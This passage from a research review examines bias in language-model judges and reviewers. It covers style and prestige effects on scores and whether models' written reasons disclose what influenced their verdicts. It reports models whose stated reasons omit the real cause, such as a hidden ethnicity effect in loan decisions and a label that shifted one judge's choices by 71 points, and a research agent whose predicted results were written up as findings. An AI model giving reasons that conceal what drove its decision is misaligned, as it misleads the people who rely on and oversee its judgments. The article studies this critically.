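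The paper reports no similar check of the hollow, flawed and enriched versions. If DeepSeek-V3 sometimes failed to introduce a real flaw, the SRR penalized judges for correctly giving the plain and "flawed" versions equal scores.

### A module that warns the judge about style

Telling a judge to think about style before scoring hardly helped. The average SBI rose slightly, to 0.581, and the AWR rose from 55.4% to 57.1%. This is discouraging for prompts like ResearchBench's, which relies on instructions to disregard extra detail.

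Ji and colleagues therefore trained a separate module, SciStyleExtractor. Given an idea, it outputs the type of style, how far the text departs from neutral presentation, and an instruction to the judge, such as not to reward elaboration. They did not change the judge, which receives both the idea and this output before scoring the idea.

A teacher judge receives an ideal description of the style, and a student judge receives the module's description. Training adjusts the module to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the two judges' outputs. The module learns to write descriptions that lead the student to score as the teacher does.

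The table shows each judge's results without and with the module, averaged over the three settings.

| Judge | SBI (lower is better) | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 80% → 89% | 90% → 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 14% → 57% | 12% → 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 46% → 88% | 57% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 62% → 69% | 63% → 83% |

The paper's main result is that the average SBI fell from 0.566 to 0.501, but only the two small models improved. Style affected the scores of the two larger models more than before. Without Llama, the average would have risen from 0.43 to 0.46.

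The module helped much more with telling good ideas from bad ones, which is odd because it was meant to detect style. It may let the judge focus on substance, or it may have learned to recognise how DeepSeek-V3 writes a hollow or flawed idea, in which case its warning identifies the worse version for the judge. The researchers trained it on 2,000 pairs and do not say whether these came from ideas outside the test. Testing the module on ideas that people had written badly, or that another model had rewritten, would show which explanation is right.

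### Machine-written papers at a simulated conference

Machine-written text has its own style, and *LLM-REVal* tested how LLM reviewers treat it in whole papers. The researchers took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics, most of them about language models. They gave each paper's keywords to a research agent, which searched the literature, chose an idea, planned experiments and wrote a paper in ICLR's format. DeepSeek-R1 then played three reviewers and an area chair. The reviewers each scored every paper before and after a simulated author reply, and the area chair added a seventh score. Papers averaging at least 6 out of 10 were accepted.

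In comparisons between papers on the same keywords, the machine-written paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human one 26%, with 8% ties. The average scores were close, at 6.21 for machine-written papers and 5.94 for human ones, but the acceptance threshold lay between them, so 78% of the machine-written papers were accepted, compared with 49% of the human ones.

DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the machine-written papers, so self-preference is one possible cause. It cannot be the only one, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also favoured those papers, by 0.18 and 0.35 points, on the three topics where the researchers tested them. DeepSeek-R1 favoured them by 0.26 points on the same topics.

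A bigger difficulty is that the research agent never ran its experiments. To save time, the researchers had it predict the results, which it then wrote up as findings. Predicted results can lack the awkward findings that real experiments produce, so the reviewers may have preferred the machine-written papers for their better-looking results rather than their prose. The study matched the papers on topic but not on apparent quality.

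The researchers removed figures and appendices from the human papers, so that these would not reveal who wrote them, and had two annotators judge each of the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead. The annotators chose the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the machine-written one in 10 (33.3%). Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The annotators clearly did not share the model's strong preference, but 30 judgments are too few to show that they preferred the human papers.

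### Polishing the prose

*LLM-REVal* comes closer to isolating style in a second experiment, in which a language model polished human papers paragraph by paragraph with instructions to keep the content. Scores rose with the share of text polished, and papers that began at 5.69 reached 5.94 at 40%. This 0.25-point gain is nearly as large as the gap between machine-written and human papers, so wording alone could account for most of that gap.

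There are two reasons for caution. Unlike Ji and colleagues, the researchers don't report checking that their rewrites kept the content. Before polishing, the papers also scored below the average for all the human papers (5.94). If the researchers picked them for their low scores, those scores would probably have risen on a second review even without polishing.

In another part of the study, the agent revised rejected papers in response to the reviews. DeepSeek-R1, whose low scores had determined which papers were revised, rated the revised machine-written papers 0.30 points higher. GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini, which had played no part in the selection, raised their scores for the same papers by only 0.10, 0.19 and 0.00, so part of DeepSeek-R1's increase was probably regression to the mean. In the polishing experiment, the steady rise in scores with the share of polished text is harder to explain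 this way.

Polishing may also make a paper easier to follow, and most conferences ask reviewers to consider presentation. A higher score for clearer writing is a bias only if the writing also raises the marks for soundness or novelty, and the experiment did not separate these from presentation. Authors who write in a second language might even benefit from a preference for polished writing, since a model can polish their English at little cost.

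### Why correlations cannot separate style from quality

The researchers measured the language of all 200 papers and compared it with the reviewers' scores. Scores correlated positively with varied vocabulary (0.28) and with difficulty on a standard readability formula (0.19), and negatively with the share of subordinate clauses (−0.27), paper length (−0.19) and sentence length (−0.14). These correlations are weak, and paper length accounts for less than 4% of the variation in scores.

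The correlations also combine two groups, machine-written and human-written papers. The machine-written papers were shorter, had a more varied vocabulary and scored higher. Any feature that distinguishes them from the human-written papers, such as a typeface that only the agent used, would therefore correlate with the score across all 200 papers, even if no reviewer responded to it. Correlations within each group would avoid this problem, but the paper does not report them.

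Even within one group, a correlation could have several causes. Careful researchers may both write clearly and run better experiments. Strong results may also take fewer words to explain than weak ones, which may need many qualifications. Statistical adjustment helps only if someone has measured quality separately from the text. The usual measure is a human reviewer's score, which may itself depend on the writing.

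Topic creates the same difficulty. Human papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more words such as "bias", "risk" and "limitation", while machine-written papers scored higher. The researchers conclude that LLM reviewers undervalue critical work, especially when its framing is negative. About 5% of the human papers stayed below the acceptance threshold through five rounds of revision, although ICLR had accepted one of them in 2024. But papers about a model's failures differ from other papers in methods and claims as well as tone. A fair test would compare a critical paper with a version of it rewritten in a more positive tone, as SciStyleBench does for ideas.

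### Machine-assisted reviews at real conferences

Another way to hold quality fixed is to compare different reviews of the same paper. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, using over 125,000 paper-review pairs from 2024 and 2025 from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They asked whether reviewers who used a language model were especially lenient toward authors who had also used one.

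Nobody had recorded who used a model, so the researchers estimated it from vocabulary. Their method treats a text as coming from a mixture

(1 − α) · P + α · Q

where P describes how often each word occurs in human text and Q how often it occurs in text from a language model. It then picks the α that makes the actual text most probable. A paper or review counts as LLM-assisted if α exceeds 0.15. At ICLR 2025 this applied to about 27% of reviews and 3% of papers. An LLM-assisted paper in this study is therefore one whose words resemble a model's, and many lightly polished papers probably count as human.

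The table gives the average ratings at ICLR.

| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews had higher scores than other reviews for both LLM-assisted papers and other papers, but the difference was 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers. A regression that adjusted for research area gave almost the same figure, 0.376. The four averages come from different papers, so the apparent favouritism may reflect differences between the papers.

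Sharma and colleagues then kept only the 10,945 papers that had received both human and LLM-assisted reviews, and subtracted each paper's average human rating from its average LLM-assisted rating. The difference was 0.340 points for LLM-assisted papers and 0.244 for human-written ones. The extra leniency of LLM-assisted reviews toward LLM-assisted papers thus shrank to 0.096 points, and the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.058).

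### How leniency towards weak papers can look like favouritism

The paper's explanation is that LLM-assisted reviews are generous to weak papers in general, and that LLM-assisted papers are more often weak. A simple model shows how this works. Let q be the rating human reviewers would give a paper, and suppose that a second kind of reviewer gives a + b · q, with b below 1. Its ratings span a narrower range, so it is most generous where q is low. If one group of papers averages d points below another, the second reviewer will seem to favour the weaker group by

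(1 − b) · d

without responding to anything except quality.

Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o fit this almost perfectly. When the researchers generated such reviews for samples of papers, nearly all the ratings were 6 or 7, so b was close to 0 and the formula predicts an apparent favouritism of about d. On a sample of all ICLR 2025 submissions, where human reviewers rated LLM-assisted papers much lower, GPT-4o seemed to favour them by 0.625 points. On accepted papers from the same conference, where human ratings of the two groups hardly differed, it showed no favouritism (−0.038). The figures for NeurIPS and ICML were also close to zero.

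The explanation accounts for less of the effect in LLM-assisted reviews. Sharma and colleagues used one randomly chosen human review to sort papers by quality, then compared the remaining reviews. LLM-assisted reviews gave the weakest group scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but hardly raised scores for the rest. About 52% of LLM-assisted papers fell into the weakest group, compared with 27% of human ones. Multiplying this 25-percentage-point difference by the increase in score gives roughly 0.1. This matches the 0.096 that remained when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, but is well below the original 0.376. Most of the original effect must have come from other differences between the LLM-assisted papers that received LLM-assisted reviews and those that did not.

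Within each of the four quality groups, the extra leniency was not statistically significant, but a real effect of 0.1 or 0.2 could have gone unnoticed because the groups contained only 173, 66, 65 and 29 LLM-assisted papers and ratings of the same paper vary widely. A regression comparing different papers still showed extra leniency of about 0.5 points in the middle of the quality range. At NeurIPS 2025, where almost all the available papers had been accepted, a similar regression showed 0.183 points on a six-point scale (p = 0.031). The comparison within papers is more trustworthy because it removes every difference between papers. It suggests that the extra leniency is much smaller than it first appeared, but does not rule it out.

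### Why the two studies disagree

*LLM-REVal* tests whether machine-written papers score higher than human-written ones, while Sharma and colleagues test whether LLM-assisted reviewers mark LLM-assisted papers down less than human reviewers do. In their data, even the LLM-assisted reviews rated LLM-assisted papers lower than human-written papers, at 4.78 against 5.37.

The papers also differ, because a capable agent wrote the simulated conference's papers from start to finish, with tidy invented results, while people wrote the real conferences' papers. Among the real papers, those with the most machine-like vocabulary tended to be weak. If LLM reviewers favor fluent machine prose and tidy results, the simulated papers would benefit from both preferences. In the real papers, weak research could easily hide a small preference for the prose.

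Finally, a model decided the scores in the simulation, while in most real reviews a person chose the rating and may have used a model only to write up the comments. Records of assisted reviews are therefore a poor guide to what a model would do alone, as area chairs' decisions show. After controlling for reviewers' ratings, area chairs whose reports seemed LLM-assisted had about 24% higher odds of accepting a paper. But when GPT-4o wrote the whole report, it accepted only 19% of a sample of papers, while the conference had accepted 47% of them.

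However, a narrow range of ratings cannot explain the result of *LLM-REVal*. It would shrink the gap between good and bad papers, but it would not rank the worse ones higher. Machine-written papers won 66% of comparisons, so the reviewers must have responded to something in them, whether the wording, the invented results or real merit. The polishing experiment suggests it was the wording. The strongest evidence against a large preference for such wording is GPT-4o's even treatment of accepted papers. But each of those samples had only 75 LLM-assisted papers, and vocabulary just over the threshold is a much weaker cue than a fully machine-written text.

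### Do longer texts score higher or lower?

The machine-written papers that won in *LLM-REVal* were about 17% shorter than the human-written ones. This conflicts with most other evidence on length. For example, some early chatbot judges and the judges in Ideation Arena preferred longer texts.

The difference between proposals and full papers may explain part of the conflict. In a short proposal, extra length often means an extra experiment or a more precise method. A full conference paper already contains these, and its length depends more on how concisely the authors write. A reviewer who rewards detail in both could therefore favour the longer proposal but the shorter paper.

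It is also possible that length had no effect on the simulated reviews. Polished papers became more like machine-written ones in both length and vocabulary as their scores rose, so the experiment does not show which change mattered. SciStyleBench comes closest to a direct test, because one of its styles is a longer version of the same idea. But the Style Bias Index measures only how much the scores changed, and Ji and colleagues do not report whether the longer versions scored higher or lower.

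## Whether the written reasons mention the influence

Few of the experiments described above tested whether the models' written reasons mentioned the cue. Most studies that have tested this had models answer questions, compare stories or decide on loans.

### Planted hints

The method began with multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues that pointed to a particular answer and read the model's chain of thought. In one test, the prompt included examples in which the first option was always correct. The cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning often justified those answers on other grounds without mentioning the cues. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found the same problem in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a question before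 answering.

Reasoning models may mention what influenced their answers more often than other models do. According to a summary by Arcuschin and colleagues, Chua and Evans (2025) planted cues such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. Reasoning models mentioned the cue's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models.

Whether models mention a cue also depends on the kind of cue. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, showed language models examples that contained cultural references and suggestive framing, visible marks on the correct answers, or correct answers that always came first. They counted mentions only where the final answer had moved in the direction of the cue. Models mentioned the references and framing most often and rarely mentioned the order of the answers, even if they were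 reasoning models. Of these cues, answer order is the most similar to the order of two ideas in a comparison, although a pattern picked up from examples is not quite the same as a standing preference for one position.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a model cites a cue as evidence when relying on it seems reasonable. Their results on photographs fit this. When classifying birds as land birds or water birds, all the models cited the background as evidence at significant rates. When classifying celebrities as blond or not, many mentioned the person's gender, but none cited it as evidence of hair colour. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, reading a model's reasons will be least likely to reveal the influences that are hardest to defend.

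### Labels on answers and stories

*The Judge Who Never Admits* applies this kind of test to model judges. Six models, all now old, compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short creative texts. After each pair, the prompt included an invented one-sentence label for each candidate, for example that one was written in 1950 and the other in 2025. Other labels gave the source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown) or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers then swapped the two labels and ran the comparison again.

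The judge had to output its choice before a brief reason, so the reason could not have affected the choice.

The paper reports two measures. Its text defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but its tables show a net figure:

verdict shift rate = (flips towards the favoured label − flips towards the other label) / number of pairs

The share of discordant pairs can be much larger than the net shift. In the invented battery example, 15% of the pairs were discordant, but the net shift was only 9 percentage points. A net shift of 71 points on 100 pairs means at least 71 verdicts flipped.

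The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly refer to the cue, averaged over the two arrangements of the labels. The paper does not explain how the researchers identified these references. For the creative texts, the table lists the shift in percentage points, followed by the acknowledgment rate.

| Judge | "New" over "old" | "Human" over "language model" | "Educated" over "uneducated" |
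|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 7 / 0% | 19 / 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 45 / 1.5% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 / 5% | 25 / 0% | 74 / 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 25 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0% | 11 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |

In the most extreme case, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted 71 points towards stories labelled as new, and none of its 200 rationales mentioned the date. No judge mentioned the author's age in its reasons for the creative texts either, although Claude's choices shifted 29 points and Qwen's 20 points towards older authors.

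On the factual answers, only two of the six judges ever mentioned the date. Qwen mentioned it in 57% of its rationales and Gemma in 46%, and they mentioned the author's education in 76% and 58% respectively. Qwen's choices still shifted 32 points towards newer answers, and Gemma's shifted 37. GPT-4o never mentioned the date, and its choices shifted by 30 points.

The source of the text was almost never mentioned in the written reasons, with a rate of 2% or less for every judge. When GPT-4o compared factual answers, those labeled "human expert" gained 18 points over those from an unknown source, and those labeled "human" gained 7, but neither label appeared in its reasons. This result is the closest to the research labels discussed earlier, which identify the work as done by a person or a model.

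Gender had little effect, with shifts between −6 and 4 points in no consistent direction, and no rationale mentioned it. Ethnicity also had little effect, yet Qwen mentioned it in 46% of its rationales for factual answers and Gemma in 25%. A reader of those rationales would suspect an ethnic bias that the choices do not show, although a net shift near zero could hide flips in both directions. The paper quotes none of these mentions, so they may have been disclaimers. If they were not, they also count against the idea that models cite only factors that seem reasonable to use.

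On average, the judges acknowledged the cue in 10% of their rationales for factual answers and 2% of those for creative texts. The researchers conclude that judges rely more on unstated shortcuts when the criteria are subjective. However, Gemma and Qwen produced 93% of the acknowledgments on factual answers, where the other four judges acknowledged the cue in about 1% of their rationales on average. The contrast between the two kinds of text therefore comes mainly from two models. It may arise because a date or someone's education can bear on whether an explanation is accurate but hardly on whether a story is good.

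The researchers also suggest that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are more transparent than closed ones. This is true of Gemma and Qwen, but Llama, which is also open-weight, seldom mentioned a cue.

### What an average over all rationales can show

The acknowledgment rate has a flaw. It counts every rationale, including those for verdicts that the cue did not change. Let f be the share of pairs whose verdict flips, a the share of rationales in those pairs that cite the cue, and b the share of the other rationales that cite it. Then

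acknowledgment rate = f · a + (1 − f) · b

Suppose 6 verdicts out of 100 flip, all towards the favoured label, and a candid judge cites the label in both rationales for each flipped pair and nowhere else. Then f is 0.06, a is 1 and b is 0, so the acknowledgment rate is 6%. The rate could fall to 3% if the judge cited the label only where it had made the difference. In a flipped pair, the judge chooses the candidate with the favoured label both times, but it would probably have made one of those choices anyway, so only one of the two rationales would cite the label.

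A low rate is therefore not a sign of concealment when the shift is small. A rate of zero is stronger evidence, but its strength depends on the number of flips. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 6 points towards factual answers labelled as human-written, and it never mentioned the label. If six pairs flipped, a judge that cites the label in 39% of such pairs would still have a 5% chance of citing it in none of them. With Claude's 71 flips, a judge would have that same 5% chance only if it cited the label in about 4% of such pairs. GPT-4o may therefore have had too few flips to show that it fairly often mentions the label, whereas Claude almost never mentioned a very large influence.

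Some of the small shifts may also be noise. The judges ran without randomness, but adding or swapping a sentence can change a close verdict for no interesting reason. A shift of 6 points could come from six verdicts flipping one way and none the other, which would be unlikely by chance, or from ten flipping one way and four the other, which would not. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts flipped in each direction or any significance tests.

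A high acknowledgment rate is also hard to interpret. Qwen cited the date in 114 of its 200 rationales for factual answers, and its net shift was 32 points. If 32 pairs flipped, the other 68 pairs contain 136 rationales, so all 114 mentions could have come from pairs where the date made no difference. That is unlikely, but the published figures do not rule it out.

When shifts are large, the figures put an upper limit on the share of flipped verdicts whose rationales could mention the influence. Claude cited the author's education in 3 of its 200 rationales for creative texts, while at least 65 verdicts flipped. Even if all three mentions came from different flipped pairs, they would cover less than 5% of those pairs. The limit is 7% for Gemma and the "human" label, 24% for Llama and education, and 35% for Qwen and education, even though Qwen has a reputation for openness on factual answers.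 The paper's main conclusion therefore holds despite the flaw, but its support comes from the large shifts rather than the averages.

### Counting only the verdicts that flipped

Arcuschin and colleagues avoid most of this problem by looking for citations only in discordant pairs, and they count a citation in either response. In the loan applications, religion was cited in 12.4% of these pairs, well below their threshold of 30%.

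In another of their loan examples, the stated reasons change with the applicant's ethnicity but do not mention it. A janitor applies for a loan and states an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor" and flagged possible fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Across 1,490 applications, the model favoured minority applicants by 6 percentage points and cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the discordant pairs.

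This measure still has a milder form of the same flaw, because chance alone changes the decision in some discordant pairs, leaving the model no influence to report. McNemar's test depends on the net and total numbers of flips, so the share due to chance can be estimated from each effect and its p-value. For religion, the net gain was about 92 approvals, and the p-value implies roughly 350 discordant pairs. If religion's influence ran in one direction, it accounts for only about 26% of the flips. A model that cited religion whenever it tipped the decision, and only then, would cite it in that share of discordant pairs, and the method would still call the bias unverbalized.

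The observed 12.4% is about half of that, so the religion example is weaker evidence of an unstated influence than it first appears. The ethnicity example is much stronger, with a net gain of about 89 approvals in roughly 150 discordant pairs. A model that acknowledged the influence would have cited ethnicity in about 60% of those pairs, but the actual rate was 1.7%.

The exact choice of a 30% threshold does not matter much, because most citation rates are well above or below it. Among the 1,185 model-attribute pairs with at least one flipped decision, 25% had citation rates of 10% or less, and 56% had rates above 50%. Only 8% had rates between 20% and 40%.

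Deciding whether a response cites an influence as a reason also takes judgment, and the researchers used GPT-5-mini to do it. Two researchers labelled 100 responses by hand, and GPT-5-mini matched their consensus on 84. Its errors were mostly false positives, such as treating a passing reference to a person's education as a reason for the decision. These errors make the tested models seem to acknowledge influences more often than they do, so the researchers probably undercounted unacknowledged biases.

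As a further check on the method, the team instructed Gemma 3 27B to base its loan decisions on a particular attribute and either to hide this or to state it. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly flagged none of the 40 stated ones. Real biases are weaker than these, so the method probably misses a larger share of them.

### How often models did cite the factor

The same study has considerable evidence that models mention what influences them. For six of the models, the researchers examined 1,926 pairs of a model and a candidate attribute, and only 49 qualified as unverbalized biases. They excluded 83% of the rest because the model had cited the attribute too often, and 17% because the effect was not significant.

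More than half of the exclusions counted in the 83% came before any test of whether the attribute affected decisions, because the model already cited it in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. The rest were excluded because the model cited the attribute in more than 30% of the discordant pairs. The paper describes these cases as significant effects in one place, but its account of the procedure puts the citation check before the significance test. The 83% therefore does not mean that the models acknowledged more than 1,500 biases.

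In these tasks, the factors with the largest effects usually appeared in the models' written reasons. Job candidates gained 20 percentage points from living in the city where the job was, 18 from a stated willingness to learn and 11.5 from international experience, and these factors appeared in the reasons for all the discordant pairs. Proficiency in English added 21.5 points and appeared in the reasons in 79% of responses. The unverbalized effects were smaller, all between 1.5 and 6 points.

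This is very different from the judge whose choices shifted by 71 points but whose reasons never mentioned the date. One possible explanation is that the hiring and loan models reasoned before they decided, while the judges chose first and then added a brief reason. Another is that hiring someone because they live nearby is easier to defend than preferring a story because it was written last year. English proficiency supports the second explanation, because the reasons for loan decisions did not mention it, though it shifted those decisions by 2 to 5 points. But its effect was also much larger in hiring, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

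Models also differ in how often they mention demographic attributes. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, it counted an applicant's background as a benefit to diversity, while in loan decisions it mentioned the background but called it irrelevant to underwriting. The researchers count both as citing the attribute, so Grok's frequent mentions of demographics partly explain why it has few unverbalized biases.

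Training a model to reason did not make it more open about its biases in this setting. Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model but lacks the reasoning training. Each had three unverbalized biases on the loan task, and the check for citations removed almost the same share of attributes (97.0% and 97.2%). The large advantage that Chua and Evans found for reasoning models may therefore apply mainly to conspicuous planted cues, though three biases per model is a small number to compare.

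### Explanations that change with the label

A search for mentions misses any cue that changes the explanation without appearing in it. Tapwal and colleagues tested for this by comparing explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. They had five small language models judge two paraphrases of the same summary with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or a credible-looking badge that carried no information. They then took the comparisons in which swapping the labels had not changed the verdict and measured how much the explanation differed from the one written without labels.

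They report that the explanations changed substantially for every judge, with an average distance between 0.75 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the paper's formula, two explanations that far apart would be close to opposite in meaning, which is implausible when both give reasons for the same choice between the same summaries. The reported figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines. It is also hard to tell how much of the change comes from what the labels meant without knowing how much the explanations change after a harmless edit to the prompt.

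A second measure scores whether the explanation's wording is closer to the label that the swap favoured or to the opposite one. The score was about 0.43 for Mistral 7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B and at most 0.10 for the other three judges. The researchers read the higher scores as a sign that the label had influenced the explanation. But an explanation unrelated to either label might be expected to score about 0.5, and all five judges scored below that.

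The results on padding are easier to interpret. The researchers added redundant text to one of the summaries and checked whether the explanation reflected the addition, for instance by praising the summary's detail. When the judges gave a direct verdict, between 30% and 55% of the explanations did so. When the researchers told the judges to use criteria such as completeness, the share rose to between 48% and 70%, perhaps because the criteria gave the judges an acceptable way to justify rewarding length. With the notes-first method described earlier, the share was between 15% and 26%.

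If length sways a language model's review of a paper or idea, the review is unlikely to mention length as a reason. It may instead describe the longer submission as thorough, which might be true but would not count as acknowledging length under any of the measures above.

### Reviews that mention the university

LLM reviewers sometimes cite an author's institution openly. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, whose experiment found higher ratings for papers from strong universities, quote several examples. QwQ-32B rated one paper 7 and wrote that its authors "are from CMU, which is a good sign" (CMU is Carnegie Mellon University). It rated the same paper 6 when the author came from the University of Gondar. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B predicted solid work from the Technical University of Munich, citing its status as a top-tier institution.

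Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite mentioned weaker universities in its reviews but, according to the paper's appendix, never strong ones. In one review, it wrote that an affiliation with Savannah State University "raises a flag for potential lack of resources and expertise" and rated the submission 6, compared with 7 under MIT's name. If the appendix is right, a reader of the reviews could notice this model's penalty for weak universities but not any bonus for strong ones.

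In other comments, the affiliation is mentioned but dismissed. QwQ wrote that Savannah State might not be a top institution, "but that shouldn't affect the review", and rated the paper 7. It rated the same paper 8 when the affiliation was Tsinghua University. Arcuschin and colleagues would count this comment as citing the university. Balasubramanian and colleagues use a stricter rule. They put reasoning that mentions a cue and then discards it in a separate category, and treat it as unfaithful if the cue changed the answer. An acknowledgment rate for reviewers would depend partly on which rule the researchers chose.

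A mention of the influence also doesn't show its direction. When a paper carried Savannah State's name, QwQ wrote that it might be the authors' first submission to a top venue and rated it 8. It rated the same paper 7 under MIT's name. The researchers call this overcompensation, but it could equally be noise, since QwQ's ratings often changed even when one elite institution's name was swapped for another's.

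It is also unclear whether an editor would see these remarks. The prompt was for a review with strengths, weaknesses and suggestions, but many of QwQ's remarks read like reasoning. One begins with "Wait", and others are reminders to focus on the content. They probably come from the reasoning trace, which the paper does not clearly separate from the review. Gemini's remarks look more like parts of a finished review, and one appears under the heading of minor concerns.

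The quotations show that some reviews mention the affiliation, but not how many. Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose the quotations as illustrations and did not count the reviews that mentioned it. Each model wrote 8,064 reviews in the main experiment, of which the paper quotes five by Gemini and fewer than thirty by QwQ. The main text says that Gemini flags weaker universities "occasionally", but the appendix says "frequently".

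The acknowledgment rates above all come from factual answers, creative texts, multiple-choice questions, and decisions about jobs, loans and university places. They may not hold for research, because the rates varied widely between tasks even for the same model and cue. Qwen cited the author's education in 76% of its reasons for factual answers and 13% of those for creative texts, and reviewing a paper differs from both tasks.

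Existing data could show how often a model's written reasons mention the influence when it rates research papers. QwQ gave different ratings to the MIT and Savannah State versions of 94 papers, and it favoured the MIT version 50 more times than the Savannah State version. This suggests that prestige accounts for about half of these differences and noise for the rest. If QwQ always disclosed the influence of prestige, it would therefore mention the university in about half of the 94 pairs. Someone would have to count the mentions in the reviews and in the reasoning traces separately, since an editor might receive only the reviews.

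## What an omission from the written reasons shows

When a review leaves out something that influenced its verdict, some researchers call it unfaithful, meaning that its reasons do not reflect how the model reached the verdict. Others call it incomplete, a milder fault that every short explanation has to some degree.

### The case for calling it unfaithful

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) sets three conditions for a faithful explanation. Its steps must be sound, and they must matter to the conclusion, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer. The explanation must also disclose all the relevant causes. If an author's affiliation changed a review's verdict but the written reasons omit it, the review fails the third condition and misleads the reader about what caused the verdict.

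A reader of Claude Sonnet 4's loan rejection, for example, would have expected the model to reject every applicant with the same debts, but it did not. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that mistakes a cyclist for a road sign and reports no obstacles ahead, so its engineers look for the wrong fault. An editor who trusts a biased review might likewise ask for more experiments, even though experiments were not what set the paper apart from an accepted one.

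Barez and colleagues accept an explanation that gives enough insight into the model's reasoning, even if it doesn't match the computation step by step. The dispute is therefore about which causes an explanation may leave out.

### Leaving things out of a short text

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a few paragraphs can only compress the many parallel computations inside a language model, so some influences will always be left out. They argue that an omission therefore does not prove the stated reasons false, although they do not claim that all such reasoning is faithful.

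Zaman and Srivastava planted hints in multiple-choice questions for three small models. Each hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, or black squares marking an option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning did not mention the hint in about 80% of cases or more. They then applied two other tests to the reasoning that had left out the hint.

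The Filler Tokens test replaces the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changes, the text contributed to it and counts as faithful. In many settings, more than 20% of the texts passed, with a high of 61%. The other test, FUR, trains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether this changes the answer it gives without written reasoning. The share of testable texts that passed was above half in every setting for Llama 3.2 3B but usually below half for Gemma 3 4B.

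FUR is a lenient test because a text passes if even one step is influential. The researchers' procedure for choosing training settings allows up to 5% of unrelated answers to change. At that rate, a ten-step text would pass by accident about 40% of the time if the accidents were independent. Filler Tokens also gave some very poor results. When Llama 3.3 70B followed a metadata hint without mentioning it, replacing its reasoning with dots changed only 1 of 659 answers.

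A more basic problem is that both tests measure whether the text contributes to the answer. If a list of weaknesses lowers a paper's rating, deleting the list will raise the rating, even if the college's name led the model to list those weaknesses. The review would pass, and the editor would still not know that the name had influenced it. The tests are good evidence that written reasons often affect the answer, but they do not rule out that readers are misled.

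Compression also does not explain why a model keeps leaving out the same thing. Gemma 3 4B switched to the metadata answer 2,927 times and, by the researchers' count, acknowledged the metadata in 15 of those cases. It switched to the professor's answer 1,821 times and acknowledged the professor in 324. The questions came from the same sets, so a shortage of space is unlikely to explain the difference.

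### Asking for more explanations

If a model omits a hint only because it cannot include everything, some of its other responses to the same question should mention it. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question to test this. Let n be the number that gave the hinted answer and c the number of those that acknowledged the hint. Their measure, averaged over questions, is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

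where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. It gives the probability that at least one of k responses acknowledges the hint. In an invented case where 8 of 64 responses do so, faithful@1 is 12.5% and faithful@16 is 91%.

Gemma's faithful@16 was close to 90% for the professor hint, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. Taking more responses made little difference to most models for the metadata and black-squares hints. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, was the main exception and improved on all three hints. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, which they attribute in their abstract to tight token limits. However, they increased the number of responses, not their length, so the experiment does not show that a model would mention the hint if it had more space.

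The increase is also weak evidence by itself, because faithful@k cannot fall as k grows. The researchers reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every hint, but the growth depends heavily on how often a single response mentions the hint. If Gemma acknowledged the professor at random in 18% of responses, a set of 16 responses would include an acknowledgment about 96% of the time. At its 0.5% rate for metadata, a set of 16 would include one only 8% of the time, and the curve would look almost flat.

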